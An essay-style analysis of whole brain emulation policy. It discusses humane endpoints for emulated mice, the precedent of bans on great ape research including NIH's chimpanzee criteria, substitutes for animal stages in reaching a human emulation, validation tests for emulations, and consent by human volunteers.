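
Sandberg told Live Science that people might have a duty to look after brain-damaged emulations, and that it is unclear whether they may store one and try to make a better version. MercatorNet quotes his concern that researchers could end up with many emulated "patients" whom they are not allowed to switch off. He was writing about human emulations. It is easier to decide what to do with a damaged mouse emulation, since a laboratory may humanely kill a live mouse that is suffering, and often has to. It should at least pause or delete an emulated mouse in the same condition.

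The remaining safeguard is to decide in advance when a run must stop. Animal researchers already do this with humane endpoints, the signs of suffering at which they end an experiment or kill the animal. For an emulation, a monitoring program could pause the run if a seizure began, or if activity in the pain pathways stayed above an agreed level for more than a few seconds. Researchers would have to set that level from recordings of live mice in pain, so this safeguard would require some animal research. The program might also miss distress in a defective emulation if it didn't follow the normal pattern.

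Stopping a run early means losing data about the worst cases, which can make a disease or a drug look milder than it is. That loss seems acceptable for most studies, because live experiments with humane endpoints have the same limitation. In the forced swim test, though, researchers need to see the mouse give up, so a monitor that ended the run before then would leave them without a result.

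## Monkeys, apes and the bans on great ape research

Nobody seems to have announced a plan to emulate a monkey or an ape. Like Eon Systems, Zanichelli and colleagues go straight from the mouse to the human. Primates still matter to any rule on emulation, because governments already treat some of them differently from others. Several countries have stopped invasive research on great apes, and anyone who wants to ban emulations of the most human-like animals could cite that as a precedent.

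### Maps that stop short of the synapse

Most maps of primate brains show which regions connect, but not which neurons. To make one, researchers inject a tracer into one spot in a living monkey's brain. Some tracers travel forwards along the nerve fibres, and others back to the cells that send signals to that spot. The researchers later kill the animal, slice its brain and count what the tracer has labelled. After many injections, they have a table of connection strengths between areas, which *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* (Magrou, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) calls a "meso-connectome".

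*A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* describes a map of connections in the macaque cortex, made using 28 monkeys. The map divides the cortex into 91 areas and gives connection strengths for 29 of them. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* draws on two large collections of data from the marmoset, a small South American monkey. The Australian collection covers 143 tracer injections in 52 animals, and the Japanese collection comes from another 52 animals. Skibbe, Rachmadi and colleagues (2023) published the Japanese data, along with brain scans, in *The Brain/MINDS Marmoset Connectivity Resource*.

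Some laboratories can follow single neurons across a whole macaque brain. *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Macaques and Humans* reports doing this for one pathway, using a virus to label its cells. Each point in the images measured 0.65 by 0.65 by 3 micrometres, over a million times the volume of a point in a scan at ten nanometres, the resolution that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for a mouse connectome. Such images show where a labelled fibre goes, but not every synapse it makes on the way.

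The most ambitious project is a Chinese-led, 25-year consortium to map marmoset, macaque and human brains. Scientists launched it at a meeting in Shanghai in September 2025, as Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025) reports. They want atlases of every cell type, its gene activity and its connections across the brain, mainly to understand disease and primate intelligence. The reported aims do not include a running model of a brain. No American institution has joined, and the American BRAIN Initiative has only begun pilot studies of this kind of anatomy.

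A full wiring map would cost far more than these atlases. If a first mouse map costs $200 million, a macaque map would cost about $17 billion at the same price per neuron. A marmoset has only a tenth of the macaque's neurons, according to *Connectomes*, a review of wiring databases. That is about 600 million neurons, which would cost about $1.7 billion to map. The marmoset's cortex is also smooth, so a microscope can reach more of it in a living animal. For a primate emulation, a marmoset looks like the better choice. None of these projects includes an ape.

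### How governments stopped research on great apes

| Place | Rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1997 | Ministers stopped issuing licences to experiment on great apes | None stated, but it was a policy that a later government could reverse |
| New Zealand, 1999 | A statute required special approval for research on great apes | Research in the interests of the ape itself or its species |
| European Union, 2010 | The animal research directive banned their use | Preserving the species, or an unexpected outbreak of serious human disease, if nothing else would do |
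| United States, 2013–2015 | NIH cut back its chimpanzee research, then ended it; harmful research came to require a permit | Research that benefits wild chimpanzees |

The British government presented its decision as a moral one, based on apes' mental abilities and behaviour. Campaigners in New Zealand asked for legal rights for apes but got a restriction on research instead. The European directive describes apes as the animals closest to humans, with the most advanced social and behavioural skills.

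The American decision began with a 2010 NIH plan to move a colony of chimpanzees from New Mexico, where nobody had done invasive research on them for years, to a Texas centre where researchers could use them again. After protests, three senators asked for an independent study of whether researchers still needed chimpanzees.

Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) was the result. Only 53 of more than 94,000 active NIH projects used chimpanzees at the time. The committee proposed that NIH fund biomedical research on them only if it met three criteria:

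1. No other suitable model exists.
2. Researchers could not ethically do the work on people.
3. Giving up the work would significantly slow or prevent important progress against life-threatening or debilitating conditions.

The committee asked that behavioural and genetic studies provide knowledge researchers couldn't get otherwise, and that they use minimally invasive methods on "acquiescent" animals, those that go along with the procedure. It concluded that most current biomedical use of chimpanzees was unnecessary. Many people asked why the committee had not recommended a ban. Jeffrey Kahn, its chair, explains in The Hastings Center's *Raising the Bar* that the committee's instructions didn't allow it to recommend one, and that nobody could rule out a future disease for which chimpanzees would be necessary.

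NIH adopted the criteria on the day the report appeared, and a working group then considered how to apply them. In its *Announcement of Agency Decision* (2013), NIH said it would phase out most of the research but keep 50 chimpanzees in reserve. According to Grens's *Retirement for All NIH Chimps*, NIH received one request to use a reserve animal over the next two years, and the applicant withdrew it.

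In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so researchers needed a permit for anything that might harm the animals. The Jane Goodall Institute's *NIH Announces End to Chimpanzee Research Program* (2015) says that invasive work would have to benefit wild chimpanzees. NIH (2015) knew of no applications for a permit, and in November it gave up the reserve. Retirement has been slow, and Prada (2026), in *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring*, counts 33 chimpanzees still waiting for a sanctuary. FOX 7 Austin's *NIH-owned chimpanzees at Texas facility to be relocated to Louisiana federal sanctuary* (2026) reports that transfers are expected to begin in early 2027.

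The criteria had mostly ended biomedical research on chimpanzees before any ban took effect, since NIH approved no new biomedical projects on them after June 2013. A strict licensing test for emulations might likewise end a line of research without a prohibition, while still allowing an application nobody had foreseen.

### Hepatitis as a test of what the bans cost

The early bans are a poor guide to how much science loses from a ban. British and other European laboratories had already stopped experimenting on apes, New Zealand had little or no such research, and everyone could still learn from chimpanzee studies in America. The American decision is a better test, especially for hepatitis research, which accounted for 44 of the 110 chimpanzee projects that NIH sponsored between 2001 and 2010, compared with 11 in neuroscience.

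Chimpanzees were valuable for hepatitis C research because they were the only animals other than people that the virus readily infected. The committee split evenly on whether developing a preventive vaccine would require them. Members disagreed about challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate an animal and then deliberately infect it. Some thought these trials were necessary to choose which vaccines to try in people. The others thought them useful but not necessary, since researchers had tested HIV vaccines in people at risk without running one first. Kahn adds that both sides expected mice with human tissue to make chimpanzees unnecessary within a few years.

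Drugs that cure most hepatitis C infections came onto the market from late 2013, but no vaccine appears to have followed. The ban may not be the reason. Researchers have had monkeys for HIV work throughout and still have no approved HIV vaccine, as critics point out in Qubit's *Durva videót hoztak nyilvánosságra egy amerikai egyetem állatkísérleteiről* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the Guardian's. Some researchers now propose challenge trials in human volunteers, which the committee had ruled out, because doctors could treat the volunteers with the new drugs afterwards.

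So the ban may have delayed a vaccine, though nobody can show that it did, and it had little effect on the development of the cures. The loss was small because NIH stopped when substitutes already existed for nearly everything else. If it had stopped in the 1980s, when researchers were still using infected chimpanzees to try to identify the virus, the loss would probably have been much larger.

### The pressure on monkey research

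In 2015 NIH stressed that its decision applied only to chimpanzees and that it would keep supporting research with other primates. That commitment now looks less secure. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced that it would close its primate laboratory, according to The Economist's *A bipartisan coalition is taking aim at animal research*. A campaigner told the magazine that NIH's director had promised to work towards ending all research on cats, dogs and primates; NIH did not comment. The Transmitter's *Nonhuman primates* reports that the Dutch Senate has ordered a major primate centre to shift its funding away from primate experiments by 2030.

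The largest of America's seven national primate centres, in Oregon, may become a sanctuary for its monkeys, which number about 5,000 by the local count. Qubit's *Menhellyé alakíthatják Amerika legnagyobb főemlőskutató központját* (2026) reports that the board of the university that runs the centre voted for the plan in February 2026 and that the conversion would cost $220–291 million over eight years. Willamette Week's *Despite Trump Administration Threats, Federal Funds Keep Flowing to Primate Center* (2026) reports that consultants had told the board weeks earlier that keeping the centre open was the cheapest option.

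So far the numbers have hardly moved. American facilities held more than 106,000 monkeys in 2025, Qubit reports, 1.5% more than a year before.

Many neuroscientists think a withdrawal would be a serious mistake. In The Transmitter's *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future*, Miller, Movshon and Tsao argue that scans of people and computer models can't match the detail of recordings from inside a monkey's brain. They add that primates have greatly enlarged frontal and parietal lobes, which rodents lack, and credit monkey research with the implants that let paralysed people control robotic arms. They have an obvious interest in the outcome. Sergiu Pașca has less to gain from continued animal research, since his organoids are among the proposed replacements, but he told The Economist that replacing animals "is just simply not on the table".

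Another objection is that the work would move abroad. In *OHSU Board to Consider Turning Hillsboro Primate Research Center Into Sanctuary* (Willamette Week, 2026), a professor at the Oregon university says closure would send the research to less regulated institutions. Miller and colleagues count 23 government-backed monkey facilities in China, where scientists face fewer barriers to invasive procedures. The head of the new mapping consortium promises to meet the ethical standards of every member country.

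### Whether the reasons apply to an emulated ape

An argument from the ape bans to a ban on emulation might run as follows:

1. Governments protected great apes because of their mental abilities, their social needs and their kinship with humans.
2. A faithful emulation of an ape would share the features that made these reasons count.
3. The bans on live research cost little.
4. So governments should also ban ape emulation, which would cost little too.

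Of the reasons for protecting great apes, their mental abilities carry over most easily to an emulation, if software can have a mind at all. By definition, a faithful copy of a chimpanzee would solve problems and remember rivals as the original did. Kinship carries over only in part. The Institute of Medicine's committee cared about genetic closeness because of the "resulting biological and behavioral characteristics", and a copy could have the behaviour without the genes. Conservation doesn't carry over, because an emulation belongs to no endangered population and making one from an animal that died naturally removes no living animal from the wild.

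Social needs are hard to satisfy in software. The committee wanted research chimpanzees to live in suitable groups. A chimpanzee has roughly 28 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. If Schons's estimate for a human scales with neuron count, one emulated chimpanzee would need about 6,500 GPUs, and a group of five more than 30,000. A laboratory would be tempted to provide scripted companions instead. In Harry Harlow's experiments in the mid-twentieth century, infant monkeys clung to cloth dummies for comfort but grew up severely disturbed. An emulation copied from an adult would already have grown up, so it might be harmed less, but it could still be lonely.

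The committee's requirement of acquiescence would give an emulation almost no protection. A live chimpanzee that holds out its arm for a needle has shown some willingness, but a programmer could make an emulated one do the same by changing a few connections. The rule would need to forbid that kind of editing or replace acquiescence with signs of distress as the test.

### Apes only, or all primates

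Apes are protected for features that come in degrees, and monkeys have many of them too. In the University of Washington experiments that Qubit describes, staff separated 28 newborn macaques from their mothers and tested their reflexes and memory while the infants screamed and clung to blankets. A macaque specialist said that such infants can't develop healthily without their mothers. When NIH announced its last transfers of chimpanzees to sanctuary, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine asked in *NIH Will Move the Last Chimpanzees Used in Experiments to Sanctuary* for monkeys to get the same chance.

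A ban on emulating apes would currently stop nothing, because no one is mapping an ape's brain for that purpose. A ban on emulating any primate would rule out a marmoset or macaque, for which some of the groundwork is under way. But it would also treat a software monkey, which might feel nothing, more strictly than Europe treats a live one, which almost certainly suffers. Banning ape emulation and strictly licensing monkey emulation would fit existing law better, even if the boundary between them is partly a matter of custom.

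### Substitutes, and the recordings an emulation needs

How much a ban would hinder research depends on what a primate emulation is for. Researchers studying vision or memory can use live monkeys and partial models as imperfect substitutes. But for researchers who want to test a method that worked on mice on a primate brain before trying it on a human one, the only obvious substitute for emulating an ape is emulating a monkey. The chimpanzee ban came after other methods had replaced most research on chimpanzees, while the alternatives to primate emulation have yet to succeed even on a mouse.

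But if governments prohibit human emulation, an ape emulation loses its main purpose as a rehearsal for it. It would fail the committee's criteria today in any case, because no treatment for a serious disease depends on it. Adding an ape ban to a human ban therefore seems to sacrifice little. That argument for an ape ban is weaker if people still intend to emulate humans.

NIH kept a reserve colony of fifty chimpanzees in captivity for two years in case someone needed them. The option of emulation could be kept open in a similar way by storing a wiring map that nobody was allowed to run, which would need only disk space and security.

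Limits on live animal research could block a primate emulation even if they don't mention software. As with the mouse, building and checking the emulation would require recordings from living animals. Decades of macaque recordings exist, but most cover only small numbers of neurons, and researchers rarely mapped the brain's wiring afterwards. Officials cite computer models as one way to reduce animal research, but building a faithful model of a monkey's brain would itself require research on monkeys.

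Invasive recordings from living apes are already almost unobtainable in the countries with bans. Researchers can still obtain brain tissue from chimpanzees that die in zoos and sanctuaries, and the committee exempted stored samples from its criteria. A laboratory could someday build an ape emulation from dead tissue and have no good way to find out whether it was faithful, or whether its distress resembled a chimpanzee's. This inability to check is a stronger reason to prohibit ape emulation than the precedent, and it would apply to monkeys too if governments ended live research on them.

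## Reaching a human emulation without emulating other mammals

A ban copied from the European species list, which leaves out humans, would make developers go straight from the fly to the human brain. A ban on non-human mammals alone would let them emulate a fish first. How much either ban would hinder human emulation depends on what developers need the other animals for.

### Four uses for the animal stages

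Researchers want to emulate animals first for four reasons:

1. In a small brain they can record a large share of the neurons, so they can learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its wiring and molecules and check whether they are right.
2. They can leave biological details out of a model one at a time to see which ones matter.
3. They can find faults in their scanning methods and software while the brains are small and mistakes are cheap.
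4. They can show funders a success before asking for much more money.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a two-part strategy. The first part, which they call "detail-first", is to learn from complete data on worms, flies and fish what a faithful emulation needs. The second is to develop technology for mammals, including cheaper wiring maps, methods of inferring function where nobody can record it, and computers with enough memory and fast enough connections. The order makes sense because discovering that a model is missing something essential costs far less in a fly than in a human brain.

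Neither part strictly requires running a whole mouse emulation, so under a ban on running one, much of the technology for mammals could still develop.

A forum essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, distinguishes scanning, which means reading the state of one particular brain, from "functionalization", which means knowing the general rules by which neurons compute and change. Developers have to scan the person they want to emulate, but they can learn the rules from any tissue that follows them.

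### Learning the rules from flies, fish and human tissue

Researchers can learn a lot about method from emulating flies and fish. The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect emulations of both within three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades, so researchers should have time to apply what they learn to human emulation. Even studying the worm has been useful. At a meeting described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Barry Bentley said that only about 1% of the worm's neuron pairs with correlated activity share a synapse. Some of the other pairs may respond to a common input, but he thinks signals outside synapses matter more than modellers assume.

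Researchers have several kinds of human data on how adult human synapses behave, which flies and fish cannot show. Zanichelli and colleagues review these data.

| Source | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring map of tissue from epilepsy surgery | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses | Only 104 cells fully proofread |
| Living slices of tissue from surgery | Recordings from single cells and connected pairs | The slice has lost most of its inputs |
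| Probes inserted during surgery | 596 neurons in eight patients, up to about 100 at once | Recordings last 10 to 20 minutes |
| Long-term implants | 1,024 electrodes in one person | They reach a small part of the cortex |
| Brain scans | The whole brain | They can't pick out single neurons |

Living slices of human brain tissue look like the best substitute for the mouse in learning the rules. Researchers can inject current into a cell to see when it fires, block particular ion channels, or stimulate one cell and measure the response in another. If surgeons recorded from tissue before removing it, a laboratory could test a slice of it and then map and stain the same cells. This would provide activity from perhaps a hundred human neurons, far fewer than the 75,000 neurons in the mouse project.

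One study of macaque cortex found that primate neurons receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than the corresponding mouse neurons, so even a rule that worked perfectly in mice might need correcting for people.

Slices are seriously limited because surgeons take them mostly from the cortex of people with epilepsy or tumours. The tissue may be abnormal, and nobody removes healthy brainstem for research. The deep regions that control pain, hunger and arousal therefore have the least human data. Researchers could still study these regions in live mice or map them in donated brains, but they can't record neurons firing in dead tissue. Laboratories can switch chosen neurons on and off with light in living mice, but not in living people. The methods available in people, magnetic pulses and deep electrodes, affect large groups of cells at once.

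David Dalrymple told the Foresight workshop that researchers should validate their findings on human brain slices and on organoids with human genomes. Organoids could show, for example, how a human variant of a receptor changes a synapse. But they are a poor guide to adult circuits, because even organoids grafted into mice for six months were only about as mature as a foetal cortex.

Scans cover the whole brain without surgery, but in less detail. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who expects digital twins of people to combine microscopic maps of small samples, statistics about larger areas and scans of the individual. The Transmitter reports that Stanford University plans to train its digital twin, announced in November 2026, on about 14,000 hours of scans from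 roughly 100 people. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that such data could produce a model that rivals those built from invasive recordings.

An earlier human-scale model gives some reason for doubt. Schons describes how researchers at Fudan University extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. After they tuned the model to brain scans, its activity correlated with the real scans at 0.75 across the cortex. It could also be trained to predict how people rated emotional images, with a correlation of about 0.66. The model achieved both results without an accurate map of anyone's synapses, so they are weak evidence that its circuits are right.

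### Finding faults and paying for the work

Researchers can do some of the debugging without any animal. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes software that grows a virtual piece of brain, gives it a hidden function and generates the noisy images and recordings that a laboratory would get from it. Contestants receive only these data and try to rebuild the working circuit. Since the organisers know the original circuit, they can see where each method fails. A group at the Foresight workshop suggested a simpler version, in which researchers delete information from an artificial neural network and try to restore what it could do.

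The foundation concedes that success on synthetic brains doesn't guarantee success on real ones. Designers can only include the kinds of fault they have thought of, and some faults might appear only when a whole brain runs. For instance, a slightly wrong brainstem might fail to keep an otherwise good cortex awake. Because a fish has a brainstem and a spinal cord, an emulated one could reveal some of these problems, but not those involving a layered cortex.

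Funding may be the hardest thing to replace if other mammals can't be emulated. Zanichelli and colleagues say that mapping a human brain would take facilities the size of semiconductor factories, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel, or synchrotrons, which produce very bright X-rays. They expect a mouse emulation to persuade funders to pay for work on that scale. Without one, a government would have to commit the money after seeing only a fly or fish emulation. Wealthy people who hope to live on as emulations might be less cautious, and Jacob Cannell told the Foresight workshop that this hope is one of the two main motives for the work. Still, a ban on emulating other mammals could delay human emulation for years by making it harder to fund.

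### Using a species the ban leaves out

Developers could also look for an animal that the ban doesn't mention. The honeybee has about a million neurons, roughly seven times as many as a fly, and none of the animal research laws covers it. Emulating one would test whether the methods work on a larger brain with a richer ability to learn. But a bee is still an insect, so emulating it would leave the same gap between insects and vertebrates as emulating a fly. The evidence that bees feel pain is also relatively strong, so a developer who chose a bee to avoid a ban on fish might not reduce the risk of suffering.

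European law covers the octopus, but American federal rules still don't. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and its ancestors separated from those of vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. A laboratory that emulated one would learn how to handle a very large nervous system, but little about how a mammal's synapses work. It would also have to build the wiring maps and genetic tools almost from scratch.

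The rat would be by far the best scientific substitute for the mouse. When the Blue Brain Project built its model of rat cortex, it filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice. The American Animal Welfare Act leaves out both rats and mice bred for research, so a ban based on its list wouldn't force a switch to the rat. A developer would need the rat only if a law named the mouse alone. Switching would then be expensive, because a rat has nearly three times as many neurons and far fewer existing maps. It would also defeat the law's purpose, since nobody thinks rats suffer less than mice. A legislature that wants to stop emulation at the mouse should therefore name mammals as a class.

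### How anyone could check a human emulation

The Carboncopies Foundation says that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. A human emulation would be harder to check against recordings than an animal one, but it would be easier to ask it questions.

The checking would have to start while the original person was alive, because scanning destroys the brain. Researchers could record the person's neurons through an implant and withhold some of the recordings from the builders. They couldn't expect the emulation to match the recordings spike for spike. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest comparing firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations between cells and responses to stimulation. Such tests can catch errors in the software as well as in the scan. If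 a simulation advances time in steps that are too large, for example, its neurons may fire in an artificial rhythm. But an implant with 1,024 electrodes has one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain, so most of the emulation would go unchecked.

Psychological tests are broader. Linssen and Koene propose a battery that includes memory, attention, planning, language, movement and social understanding. The emulation's scores should match the original's, good or bad. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. People's scores vary from day to day, so the original would need to take the tests several times for researchers to know how large a difference to worry about.

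Personality is harder to test, because losing a body could change anyone's needs and goals. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest testing soon after the upload, before the emulated person has had time to adapt. They call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity.

Personal memories would make a particularly good test. Before the scan, the person could describe to an independent examiner some memories of events that appear in no diary, message or photograph. A model trained on the person's diary would have to guess at these events, whereas a faithful emulation should remember them, including the details that the person had wrong. Those shared mistakes would be better evidence than shared facts, because a model could work out many of the facts from other sources.

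Nobody yet knows whether a wiring map preserves enough to pass this test. The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation offer $100,000 to the first team that decodes a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. In November 2025 they gave four smaller awards for progress, but no one had won the main prize. Researchers could attempt the decoding in animals without running an emulation, so almost any ban would still allow it.

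### What an emulated person's word is worth

An emulated person could also say whether they were in pain. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that people never have access to experience without some report of it, even if the report is only a thought in working memory, and that a faithful emulation would therefore have experiences too. The claim about access is contestable, since a pain seems to hurt before anyone thinks about it. Even if it is true, someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel could reject the conclusion, because they would expect a perfect emulation to say "it hurts" without feeling anything.

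For those who think the right organisation is enough for experience, the value of an emulation's testimony depends on what causes it. Language models can describe pain fluently because they learned from text in which people described it. If an emulation's speech came from copied circuits that nobody had trained on language, its reports would have much the same kind of cause as a human's. That advantage would be lost if builders tuned the model until it talked like the original person, so they should fit it to neural recordings and use the person's speech only for testing.

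Even honest testimony can be wrong. After some strokes, people sincerely deny that they are paralysed, and an emulation with similar damage might insist that it was well. Operators could also run fifty slightly different versions and present only the one that said it was happy, so an inspector would need the logs of all fifty.

### Moving the first serious errors into a human mind

If rules banned the animal stages, the first mammal that builders emulated would be a person, and they would still be likely to make the mistakes of a first attempt.

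Linssen and Koene describe some ways an emulation could go wrong. If the software missed synapses, the emulation could lose memories, as in amnesia. Running it for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, and some design choices might cause mental disorders that don't exist in nature. The builders would also have to adjust the model over many runs, as they would with a mouse, and a version that was almost right might be a terrified person who didn't know where they were. They could discard hundreds of such versions before one worked, which would be a terrible result for a rule intended to prevent suffering.

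Supporters of skipping the mammals can answer that a human volunteer, unlike a mouse, can consent. This argument has some force, because many people would rather put a risk on someone who has accepted it than on an animal that never could, and a volunteer who was already dying would lose little by being scanned after death.

But if an emulation is a new person, the volunteer can't consent for it, any more than parents can consent for a future child. Even if it is the same person, consent has to be informed, and without a working emulation of any mammal, nobody could tell a volunteer how likely the worst outcomes were. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 says that experiments on people should build on the results of animal experiments, largely for this reason. Regulators now accept other evidence for some drugs, but for a human emulation that evidence would come from brain slices, synthetic circuits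 and much simpler animals.

The emulated person also has to be able to withdraw consent. Linssen and Koene imagine a suffering emulated person asking the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, but note that operators or the law might restrict that choice. A right to be paused would be easier to guarantee. The volunteer could also leave instructions beforehand about when to stop the emulation, in case it was too damaged to ask.

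An emulated person could report milder faults, such as colours looking wrong or one hand feeling numb, that might take months of experiments to discover in a mouse. That could reduce the number of faulty versions the builders had to run. Reports would help least with the worst faults, because those are the most likely to prevent someone from speaking clearly.

A successful mouse emulation wouldn't make the first human one safe either, because it couldn't reveal faults in language or in a person's sense of who they are, and a human brain might need different synapse settings. But it could reveal faults that any mammal emulation could share, such as a pain system that never switches off, before anyone risked them in a person.

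Builders who could not emulate other mammals first could reduce the danger by assembling the human model in parts and first running the whole brain under simulated general anaesthesia. They could compare its activity with recordings from anaesthetised patients, then wake it for a few seconds at a time. This would be much better than starting with a fully awake emulation. But they would eventually have to wake it, and a human would be the first emulated mammal exposed to any faults they had missed.
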